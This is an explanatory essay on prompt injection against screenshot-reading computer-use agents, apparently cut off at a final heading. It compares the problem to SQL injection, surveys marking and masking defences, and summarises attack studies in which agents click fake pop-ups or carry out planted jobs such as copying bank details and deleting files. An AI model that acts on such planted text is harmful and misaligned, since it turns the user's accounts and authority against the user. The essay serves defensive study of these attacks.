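# Why agents that read screenshots cannot reliably separate instructions from data

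## How a screenshot agent works and what separating instructions from data means

A screenshot agent is an AI system that operates a computer by looking at pictures of its screen. It clicks, types and scrolls much as a person would, using the accounts and permissions of whoever gave it the task. It is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text or actions.

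A screenshot agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write. An inbox, a shop page or a chat window shows the software maker's buttons next to text from anyone who can send a message or post a review, and the model receives all of it in one image. If a stranger's text contains an order, the agent may carry it out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for operating a desktop with the Claude models, warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in webpages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Database programmers have faced a version of this problem since the 1990s and can reliably prevent it by keeping instructions separate from data. It is much less clear that an agent reading pixels can do the same.

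### The loop

The model controls the computer only through a program that the developer writes. In the exchange that Anthropic's guide describes, the program sends the model the user's task as text and a list of 17 available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model often begins by requesting a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model then outputs an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the image and 742 from the top. The program performs the click, captures the screen again and returns the new image. This loop continues without further input from the user until the model replies without requesting an action. Microsoft's *computer use* guide describes the same loop.

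The model can also output several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing text and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order, so the click and the typing can both finish before the model receives another screenshot. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to ask before each action in the group. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the interface and check a new screenshot after every few actions.

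The agent chooses each action based on the task, what has happened so far and the latest screenshot. On-screen text should influence that choice. It may be a label on a required postcode field, an error message with instructions to try again, or a button marked "Continue", and an agent that ignored all of these would make no progress. The difficulty is whose text can steer the agent, and how far.

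### Why agents read pictures

Early agents read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at the page. Others read the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that a program exposes for screen readers. According to *GUICrafter* (Fan, 2026), agents moved to screenshots because these text sources were inconsistent, changed often and did not scale well.

Some software offers no usable text. According to *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program that draws its own content may expose no accessible elements for it. Entries in a long list may also be missing from the accessibility tree until the program draws them. A remote desktop shows another machine's screen as images, so the machine running the agent receives the buttons only as pixels. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) adds media timelines and image-only controls to these cases.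 Ordinary native applications are also a large part of the demand for screenshot agents. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* presents computer use as a way to test them and to automate tools that have only a graphical interface.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses only screenshots in its main experiments because they are available on every platform. Its 300 tasks cover Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of them on average, compared with 77.3% for people. The leading models beat the human success rate on Linux but trailed it by more than 25 percentage points on iOS and macOS. Agents that read the screen as a picture therefore work well enough for people to give them real tasks.

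Agents that work only in a browser have less need for screenshots, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer a separate browser tool that reads the page itself. Researchers are also building agents that combine methods. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, give one agent code, the accessibility tree and screenshots, and let the model choose among them. With GPT-6 Astra, their system scored 72.37% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks that gives partial credit. That was 3.55 points higher than an existing interface that also offers all three. Liu and colleagues raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent on Mac tasks from 41.1% to 50.0% by using accessibility data wherever a program supplied it, in preference to screenshots. On tasks where that data was missing or unreliable, the rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.3%.

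Both designs still use screenshots. Liu and colleagues fall back on them for canvases, remote desktops and misleading accessibility trees. In the trajectories that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents often looked at a screenshot to understand the situation and then acted through the accessibility tree. An agent that uses both may therefore click more precisely but still rely on pixels to understand what is happening. Liu and colleagues note that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. A screenshot also doesn't show who put the word there.

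### What separation looks like in a database

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a website lets customers type their name to look up their balance, and the site's programmer builds the query by pasting the typed name into a sentence of SQL. For a customer called tom the database receives this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
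```

Now somebody types `tom' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The pasting produces a different query:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after tom closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as a further condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets everybody's balance. In this attack, called SQL injection, the typed text enters the form as data and becomes an instruction on the way to the database.

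The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard web-security reference, this style forces the programmer to define all the SQL first and pass in each value later. If the same visitor types the same string, the database looks for a customer whose name is exactly that string, including the quotation marks, and finds nobody.

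The visitor can type anything, because no character in a value can change the part of the query that decides what the database does. This arrangement therefore works without inspecting the input for malice. OWASP contrasts it with escaping, in which the program still pastes the value into the query but first neutralises dangerous characters. OWASP calls escaping frail, strongly discourages it and will not guarantee that it stops every injection. Escaping works only if the programmer has anticipated every trick possible in that particular database.

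GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) mentions that some parts of a query cannot take placeholders. For these parts, such as table names and sort order, OWASP tells programmers to choose from a fixed list of permitted values. The placeholder's guarantee therefore depends on a programmer knowing in advance which slots outsiders will fill and what kind of thing belongs in each. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre doubted that language models will ever have a counterpart to the placeholder.

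### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. In early cases, the attacker was usually the person at the keyboard, trying to get around a chatbot's rules or extract its hidden instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. When a program fetches web pages, documents or emails for a model, anyone who can write them can put instructions in front of the model. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

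Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect prompt injection worked on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let that chat read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. With email, the victim does not even have to visit a page, because the attacker sends a message and an automated assistant processes it. If the assistant can also send mail, it could forward the planted text to other inboxes, and the attack would spread as a worm. Greshake and colleagues also built an example with the prompt hidden in an image. A visual prompt injection is an attack in which planted text reaches the model through an image. For an agent that sees only screenshots, every indirect injection from the screen is visual.

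An attacker can do this without breaking into any system. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a set of test attacks on such agents, assumes an attacker who writes only where he is allowed to, such as on his own shop page or in an email he sends. He doesn't know the user's task or how the agent works, and he leaves text where agents are likely to come across it.

### Confused deputies and user authority

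Planted text does harm because the agent has the power to act. Computer security had a name for this situation long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

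Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program like this, with legitimate permissions that an outsider tricks it into using on the outsider's behalf. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but could not give it one for the billing records because he never had one.

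A screenshot agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler, which had two authorities that a better system could keep apart. The agent acts only on its user authority, which covers the accounts, sessions, files and payment rights its user granted it. Cao and colleagues mention banking logins, card details and sensitive documents. An agent with control of the whole computer can also alter files and run commands, which an agent confined to a browser cannot. When the agent clicks "Pay" on a bank's website, the bank's server receives a request from a signed-in customer, and the request is the same whichever text on the screen prompted it.

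### The electricity bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, which arrived by email. The agent opens the inbox and finds the bill. The same window also shows a message from a stranger, asking whatever software is reading the inbox to do something the user never asked for. The developer's program sent the user's own request to the model as text, so that request is not on the screen. Everything else the agent knows about the job comes from the screenshot.

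| Part of the screen | Who wrote it | Does the agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Window frame, taskbar | Maker of the operating system | Yes, to find the right window |
| Folder list, search box, "Reply" button | Maker of the mail program | Yes, to move around |
| Sender's name beside each message | The mail program displays it, but the sender usually chose it | Yes, to find the bill |
| Subject and body of the bill, with the amount, due date, customer number and payment details | The electricity company | Yes, the payment depends on them |
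| Subject and body of the other message | The stranger | Only to see that it is not the bill |

The user wrote neither the electricity bill nor the stranger's message. The untrusted region is the part of the screen whose content an outsider can write, and it includes both, because the electricity company is an outsider too. An agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote could not pay the bill.

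Ignoring commands would not work either, because bills are full of them. "Pay by the 20th" is grammatically a command, and the agent should take account of it on a bill but ignore it in the stranger's message. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs the user's request and the provenance of each piece of content, meaning a record of who supplied it. The request limits the agent to taking an amount, a date and a payee from the bill, so the agent should not forward last year's tax return because the bill tells it to.

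An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data in an inbox could still be defrauded. If the stranger had sent a convincing forged bill, the agent could treat every word of it as data and pay the wrong account, just as a parameterised query will look up a false name. People fall for forged bills too, and the protection is to check the payee. Separating instructions from data is instead meant to stop text that has no role in the task from determining what the agent does with the user's authority.

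A boundary between instructions and data needs unforgeable marking and enforcement. Unforgeable marking means that untrusted content carries a mark its author can't imitate or cancel. Enforcement guarantees that the system never follows marked data as an instruction.

A parameterised query identifies the data and prevents it from acting as instructions. It sends the value separately from the SQL, so nothing typed into the value can be read as SQL, and the programmer has settled what the query does before the value arrives. OpenAI's guide gives developers the corresponding rule for agents: nothing the agent reads on a screen or gets back from a tool can authorise an action, and the user's instructions take precedence over all of it. The rule is right, but writing it down is not enough. A model may act on a stranger's text even when that text is correctly labelled, and a program that cannot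 tell which text is the stranger's cannot apply the rule.

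## The structural argument: why a picture has no place for a boundary

Developers have two main ways to mark untrusted text before a language model reads it. They can reserve certain symbols for their own use and delete those symbols from the untrusted text, or they can transform the untrusted text so that all of it looks different from the instructions. These marks are hard to forge, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the text as data, because it only learns to respect them. When the model reads a screenshot instead, most of the marking is lost too.

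### Marking in text

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model works with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Since the vocabulary is finite, a developer can add entries to it and reserve them for special purposes.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses reserved tokens to separate the developer's prompt from outside data. The system takes the two as separate inputs, and an ordinary program joins them with the reserved tokens before they reach the model. The program also deletes any string in the data that would be tokenized as a reserved token. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one such string can join the two halves of another. If a stranger types the exact separator into an email, the program removes it before the model receives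 the text.

Chen and colleagues found that inexact copies of the separator, with small changes of spelling, spacing or wording, can get through. Against ordinary models, the best succeeded 96% of the time, as often as the real separator. With the full defence, the figure fell to 1%.

Much of that improvement comes from training, since a reserved token means nothing to a model until it has learned what the token is for. Chen and colleagues trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, on examples of which up to half had an extra instruction in the data part that the correct answer ignored. They then tested whether planted text could make the models print a fixed phrase. Hand-written attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases after this training, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model's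 internals still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Outsiders rarely have that access to a commercial model, but attacks written by another language model still succeeded in 9% and 36% of cases. In all these successful attacks, the models followed planted text that was in the part of the input marked as data.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, marked data without retraining the model by changing the untrusted text and explaining the change in the developer's instructions. They tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Putting symbols before and after the document roughly halved the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they advise against this method because anyone who learns the symbols can write them into a document. Their second method,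 datamarking, puts a symbol between all the words, so every part of the text is marked. It cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%.

The symbol can also be a random string that changes with every request. An attacker has a one in *Nᵏ* chance of guessing a string of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of thirty. The third method rewrites the whole document in an encoding such as base64, which only the stronger models could read without mistakes. This method reduced the attack success rate to zero for summaries and 1.8% for question answering.

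Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why any of this works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and found that it helped mainly by breaking the planted phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If that holds generally, the marked text is less effective as an instruction because it is garbled, and the model need not have learned anything about who wrote it.

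### "Next token"

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the problem comes from how language models work, not from any particular marking scheme. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, which is why a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model handles both with the same process, predicting the next token from all the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve him. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence both affect the prediction.

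On this view, language models don't inherently separate instructions from data, and detecting attacks, training models to rank their sources and highlighting the data are all attempts to impose that separation. David C calls the models "inherently confusable". Better permissions could fix Hardy's compiler, but he expects that developers can only make prompt injection rarer and less damaging. He still recommends marking the data, because it makes attacks harder, and he warns against any product that claims to stop them. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

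The structural argument is a good argument that nothing guarantees an agent will separate instructions from data. It is much weaker evidence about how often agents fail, because a model that follows every instruction from a stranger and a model that follows one in a million both only predict the next token.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the intuition into a proof. A model looks up the vector for each token in one shared table, so the word "send" starts with the same vector whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Suppose someone has a single vector from inside the model and must guess whether it came from trusted text. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser has this error rate:

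```
lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)
```

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of vectors from trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, so guessing which kind of text a vector came from is no better than chance, and 1 when they don't overlap, so the guess can always be right. Trusted and untrusted text share words, so TV is below 1 at the input and some error is unavoidable.

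The proof is weaker further into the model, where a vector also reflects the text around it, including any earlier separator. The two collections could therefore in principle move apart. Pant and colleagues assume that the collections never separate completely. That is plausible, but it is most of what they set out to prove. They also don't estimate the overlap, and a TV of 0.9998 would mean only one error in 10,000. Their list of designs the theorem doesn't cover is more useful. It includes separate encoders for trusted and untrusted input, and an outside program that decides which actions to permit.

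Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built something close to another design on that list by changing how a model pays attention. Attention is the step in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens, in proportion to a score. Normally the score depends only on what the two vectors contain. They added a term that depends on where the tokens came from:

```
score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]
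```

The first term is the ordinary score. In the second, *r* is a label from 0 for the operator to 3 for an untrusted source, and *B* is a four-by-four table. Before the final round of training, the entries that govern how the model's own tokens and the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones are strongly negative, so untrusted text gets little weight however it is phrased. On four test sets, planted instructions succeeded against the unmodified LLaMA-3-8B 17.2% to 32.5% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report rates near zero for their version.

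Two features of this design matter for screenshots. First, the application has to label every token, which is easy when it assembled the text itself. Second, the training examples labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the surrounding document as permitted content. A mail program can't identify which sentence of an email is the attack. If it labelled the whole email untrusted, the model would presumably learn to ignore legitimate content too, such as an electricity bill.

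### From screen to vision tokens

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, processes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. The model divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector. The model then averages these vectors in blocks of four by four, which leaves 256, and converts each to the length its language part uses. The resulting vision tokens join the same sequence as the vectors for words. Each vision token covers a square 56 pixels wide, with room for two or three lines of ordinary text.

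Other models use a finer grid. The Claude models use one vision token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL reaches the same size by merging 14-pixel patches two by two (*S²Prune*, 2026). *VTCBench* (2025) lists 28 pixels for GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL and 32 for the newer Qwen3-VL. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts 35,344 patches in an image 6,000 pixels square. That is a grid of 188 by 188, so the patches must be 32 pixels wide.

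A screenshot of the inbox that is 1,120 pixels wide and 840 high divides into 40 columns and 30 rows of 28-pixel squares, or 1,200 vision tokens. If the stranger's message fills the rectangle from 300 to 820 pixels across and from 410 to 500 down, its left edge falls inside the square that runs from 280 to 308, and none of its other edges lines up with the grid either.

| | Columns | Rows | Vision tokens |
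|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screenshot | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Squares the message touches | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Squares entirely inside the message | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Squares that also contain pixels from outside it | | | 44 |

More than half of the tokens that cover the stranger's message also cover something else, such as part of a button or the edge of the bill. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, uses the same rule, counting every token whose square overlaps the region by even one pixel. A token can have only one origin label, so a scheme like the one that Zhang and colleagues propose would have to label each of these 44 mixed tokens either trusted or untrusted. Labeling them all untrusted would include about 16,000 pixels that the stranger didn't write, while labeling them all trusted would let in about 40% of the message's area.

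The mixed squares are the smaller problem, because a program that controlled the layout could eliminate them by lining the message up with the grid. The larger problem is the other 36 tokens, which cover only the stranger's pixels but carry no record of that. The encoder also usually passes information between squares, so traces of the message spread beyond the 80 tokens that cover it.

Images have no symbols that a developer can reserve to mark boundaries. A filter in front of a text model can check whether the data contains one of a few forbidden strings. A 28-pixel square in colour, however, is 2,352 numbers, each from 0 to 255, and the encoder turns any combination of them into a vector. No combination is reserved for the developer, and a stranger's message can display any of them within its own rectangle. There is also nothing to escape, because no pattern of pixels has a fixed function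 as the quotation mark does in SQL.

The developer also can't label the image through its file metadata, because Claude models receive none of it, according to Anthropic. Any label has to come through the pixels, the text around the picture or a change to the model itself.

### A border drawn on the image

The developer's program could draw a coloured frame around the stranger's message and tell the model, in text, that everything inside the frame is data. But a page can contain an identical frame, or a fake bottom edge halfway down with more text underneath. Fixed delimiters fail in text for the same reason, though there a filter can at least delete the copies. Deleting every line from a screenshot that a model might mistake for the edge of a frame would ruin most legitimate pages.

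Randomness helps, as it does in text. The program can take the screenshot once the page has appeared, then draw a frame in a new random pattern. The page's author cannot copy a pattern that didn't exist when he wrote the page. A rough imitation might still fool the model, as near-miss separators fooled untrained text models almost every time. So a random frame recovers a good part of the marking if the model can reliably tell patterns apart. The frame also covers some pixels, and the program has to know where the message is before it can draw one.

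### Separate crops with text labels

The program could instead crop the message out of the screenshot and send it as a separate image, preceded by a line of text saying that a stranger wrote it. Anthropic already advises developers to introduce each of several images with a short text label, for convenience. The developer's program writes the label as text tokens, which nothing inside a picture can produce. The model also divides each image separately, so every vision token from the crop comes only from the stranger's message. For an individual region, this marking is as unforgeable as the reserved tokens used with a text model.

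The crop measures 520 by 90 pixels and adds only 76 vision tokens to the 1,200 for the original screenshot with the message painted over. But it makes clicking harder. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the model returns positions relative to the image it processed. To click a link in the crop, the program has to work out which crop the position refers to, then add 300 pixels across and 410 down.

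The greater loss is context, because a message cut away from its sender's name and its "Reply" button is harder to interpret. Anthropic warns developers against cropping out important surroundings just to enlarge some text. Cropping a busy screen also takes many images. An inbox that lists 30 messages would take 31 images per step, and Anthropic allows at most 600 images in one request, so an agent that kept its whole history would exceed that limit within 20 steps. As with the frame, somebody also has to tell the program where to cut.

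### A provenance mask from the browser or operating system

The software that draws the screen has information about it that the screenshot lacks. A browser, for example, records which site each page came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) uses this to label everything an agent reads from a page with the page's origin, meaning its protocol, host and port. These labels distinguish a bank's page from a shop's page, but not the "Reply" button in an inbox from a stranger's message, because the mail site's server sent both. Outside the browser, the origin can be lost too. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) examined Android apps with embedded web pages, and the accessibility fields it inspected omit each element's origin.

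A mask that divides a single page needs a rule for which regions count as user-generated. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) call a region user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. A timestamp on a post is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. This rule is stricter than necessary, since nobody can fit an instruction into a timestamp, but two people applying it should reach the same answer.

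Seip and colleagues' system derives the mask from the accessibility tree. A language model receives the page's structure with every piece of text replaced by its length, so that the page's content cannot influence it, and proposes rules for which parts the operator controls. A later step checks those rules against the actual text and can only withdraw trust. The system covers all of the page's content at first, then uncovers what the rules permit, because wrongly showing a stranger's text could lose the user money, while wrongly hiding a button is only inconvenient. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the labeller, they report that no untrusted free text got through, compared with 44.1% for an earlier method that looks for untrusted parts to cover.

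The accessibility tree does not always match the screen, however. Web pages can remove elements from it or move them to a different branch, and visible regions may appear in it as empty containers. The rule of covering everything unknown keeps such regions safe but prevents the agent from seeing them. A remote desktop, or a program that draws its own content, could be covered entirely. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's software already has a correct division of the screen.

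Even with a correct mask, the program has no way to give it to today's models, which have no input for one. It must either change the model, and still deal with the 44 mixed squares, or paint over the untrusted pixels before the model sees them. Painting is exact to the pixel and enforces the boundary, because text the model never receives cannot influence it. But painting also removes the electricity bill, so the agent must get the amount and the payment details some other way.

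### Page text in place of pixels

If the problem is the pixels, the agent could read the page's text instead, which would make all the text methods available again: reserved tokens, filters, random symbols between words, encodings and an origin label on every token.

An agent that reads a page's code instead of a screenshot must still work out who wrote each piece of text. A product page's code, for example, contains both the shop's description and its customers' reviews, and a program has to use the structure to tell them apart. The code also includes text that no person would see, much of which a screenshot leaves out. Seip and colleagues cite earlier attacks that hide form fields in a page's code or plant text in the labels meant for screen readers. An agent that reads only code also loses access to the canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls that made screenshots necessary,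 and if it falls back on a screenshot for those, it has the original problem again.

### On-screen text that the agent has to follow

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly and the agent knew who had written every word on the screen, it would still have to decide which words to act on.

An agent should usually follow a program's own form labels and dialogs, since the user chose the program. But the program's text often includes words that an outsider chose, such as the title in a calendar reminder or the file name in a download dialog.

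Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. A landlord emails a tenant the steps for registering with a new payment site, and the tenant asks the agent to do what the email says. The email should count as untrusted, but following its instructions is the task. Choudhary and colleagues describe the opposite case, where a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review word for word into a product's description field. The review contains a sentence telling the reader to put it in a different field. The agent should copy that sentence without acting on it. The email and the review would both be marked untrusted, and the agent can tell only from the user's request that it should treat them differently.

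Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, studied this difficulty in agents that control robots and edit photographs, and named it trust boundary confusion. A sign telling a vehicle to turn right could direct it around a roadblock, but a sign with the same words could direct it over a cliff. Both reach the model as pixels, with no record of who put them up. The vehicle would hit the roadblock if it ignored all signs, but anyone could misdirect it with a sign if it obeyed them all.

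Chang and colleagues tested seven models with both helpful and misleading signs. The models could read the signs well but often made little use of them in their plans. Those with better spatial perception gave more weight to the malicious signs than to the helpful ones. Six existing defences stopped harmful signs, but largely by making the models ignore useful ones too. The team also built a system of several models that separated perception from decisions. It kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success of misleading ones to about 3%. The main tests were small, with 250 image-editing cases and 100 robot cases, and the models included GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. None of the tests involved a computer screen. The results are decent evidence of a trade-off between following harmful signs and ignoring useful ones, but poor evidence of how often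 a current screenshot agent would make either error.

Content can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish choosing an action from finding where on the screen to perform it. An agent may correctly decide to type into the description field, then click the wrong field because an advertisement confused it about the layout. Marking the advertisement "do not obey this" doesn't help, because it contains no instruction.

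### Marking the whole screenshot as data

Developers can answer much of this argument by marking the entire screenshot as data. The screenshot reaches the model between pieces of text that an attacker doesn't control, and a page can display an image of a separator but can't produce the separator token. The screenshot can therefore be marked as firmly as Chen and colleagues mark a document, though whether models honour such marks has to be tested by experiment. The user's request arrives as text outside the screenshot, so OpenAI's rule that nothing on the screen can authorise an action has a clear meaning. This boundary surrounds the image but doesn't separate instructions from data within it.

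Text agents can have the same gap. If a program passes a fetched web page to a model as one block, the site's own words and its visitors' comments share one mark. But the program can put a reserved token between any two characters of that block, so it can add one wherever it knows the author changes. To do the same for a picture, it needs a separate map of the screen and one of the imperfect remedies above.

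Seip and colleagues reject marking the whole screen as untrusted because it would make the agent useless. That is true of a design like theirs, in which the model that plans never sees untrusted content. A looser rule would let the agent use anything on the screen to carry out the user's request, but not to change the request. This rule is enough when a stranger's email asks for something unrelated, such as forwarding last year's tax return, because the agent can see that the user never asked for this without knowing who wrote the email.

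Marking the whole screenshot as data is not enough when a stranger's text looks like a step in the task. Suppose an email contains a box, in the mail program's own colours and lettering, with a notice that the electricity company has new bank details. An agent paying the electricity bill should take account of such a notice if it is genuine. But a genuine notice and an imitation would both be marked as data and both concern the payment, so the agent could use only their appearance in the picture to tell them apart.

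## Attack experiments on agents that read images

The structural argument leaves open how often current agents fail, how much an attacker has to know, and whether models have learned to resist attacks anyway. Researchers study these questions by showing an agent planted text or altered images and counting how often it does what the attacker wanted. Attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team let the attacker do and what it counted as success.

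### Fake pop-ups

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, put fake pop-up windows on agents' screens while they worked. The windows looked suspicious enough that an experienced person would ignore them. The agents attempted 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a web benchmark. Some agents saw only screenshots. Others, called Set-of-Mark agents, saw screenshots with a numbered tag on each clickable element and also read the accessibility tree. The team tested both kinds with five models from 2024.

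Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the pop-up. On average, agents did so in 86% of the steps at which a pop-up was on the screen. For agents that saw only screenshots, the rate ranged from 80% to 100% depending on the model. The test program discarded these clicks and let the agent carry on, so an agent that kept clicking the same pop-up added to the count every time.

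A user cares more about whether the agent clicks even once during a job, and that rate can be much higher. When the team repeated a warning about pop-ups at every step, the GPT-4 Turbo agent clicked at only 5.9% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. If every step carried the same independent chance *p* of a click, the chance of at least one click in *n* steps would be:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
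```

If each step carried an independent 5.9% chance of a click, the chance of at least one click over the 15 steps that each OSWorld task allowed would be about 60%. The observed figure was lower, probably because some tasks ended early and the clicks clustered in others. Even so, a low rate per step can become a serious risk over a long task.

By default, the attacker knew what the user had asked for and exactly where the pop-up would appear. An advertiser would rarely know the user's request. With GPT-4 Turbo reading screenshots, the rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% when the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, but only to 90.0% when the pop-up showed a generic virus alarm. When the attacker didn't know the position, the rate fell to 11.3%, because the agent had trouble locating the pop-up. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge relatively unnecessary, which is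 fair for the agents with numbered tags but not for the ones that saw only pixels. Current agents find buttons on a screen much more reliably, so this difficulty probably no longer protects them.

The agents were also weak. Without any attack, the screenshot agents finished only 6% to 22% of the OSWorld tasks, which the team had chosen for being easy. An agent that is unsure what to do next may click on whatever looks like the clearest next step. Consistent with this, the pop-ups often failed when the agent had an obvious alternative, such as a terminal window on a task that called for typing commands.

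### Malicious tasks on five websites

VPI-Bench, presented at ICLR 2026, assumes an attacker without such knowledge. Cao and colleagues built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, and planted malicious requests in 306 test cases. The requests appeared in pop-up advertisements on the first three sites and in ordinary messages on the other two.

The planted requests described whole jobs, such as finding a file with bank details on the user's computer, copying the details into a form and then deleting the file. Cao and colleagues recorded whether the agent attempted the job and whether it completed it. A single click was not enough to count as success. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on both questions. On 100 logs that the team also labelled by hand, the vote matched the labels for attempts 98% of the time and for completion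 95% of the time.

Attempt and completion rates can differ a lot. UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces, attempted 79% of the malicious jobs on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but was not capable enough to complete any of them. Its completion rate alone would have made it look safe.

The share of malicious jobs completed, in per cent and averaged over three runs, was as follows for some of the agents:

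| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The browser-only agents can read a page's code, and the planted text was in the code as well as on the screen, so their results don't show the effect of reading pixels alone. The first two rows are the relevant ones for screenshot agents.

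Sonnet 3.5 resisted nearly all the attacks in advertisements but carried out about half of the attacker's tasks that arrived in messages. On Booking and the BBC site, it usually recognised the attack and declined. On Email, both Claude models did so in fewer than 16% of cases. An advertisement that asks for files is irrelevant to summarising the news, but an agent helping a user reply to messages is supposed to look for requests, and the attacker's message contains one.

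Cao and colleagues tested this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email site. The agent attempted 97% of the malicious jobs when the user asked it to reply to emails, and 17% when the user asked for a summary of them. Each request had only ten cases, run three times, but the gap is large. It supports the worry about planted text that resembles a step in the user's task. Summarising also gives the agent no reason to start writing an email, so the malicious job takes it further from the user's task.

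Placing the planted message first or last in the inbox made no consistent difference, and neither did warning the agent about prompt injection in the developer's instructions. Nobody was watching the screen during these tests, and a person who saw the messages might well have stepped in. On the other hand, the team didn't revise its planted text in response to the agents' behaviour, as a persistent attacker would.

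### A single rectangle on the page

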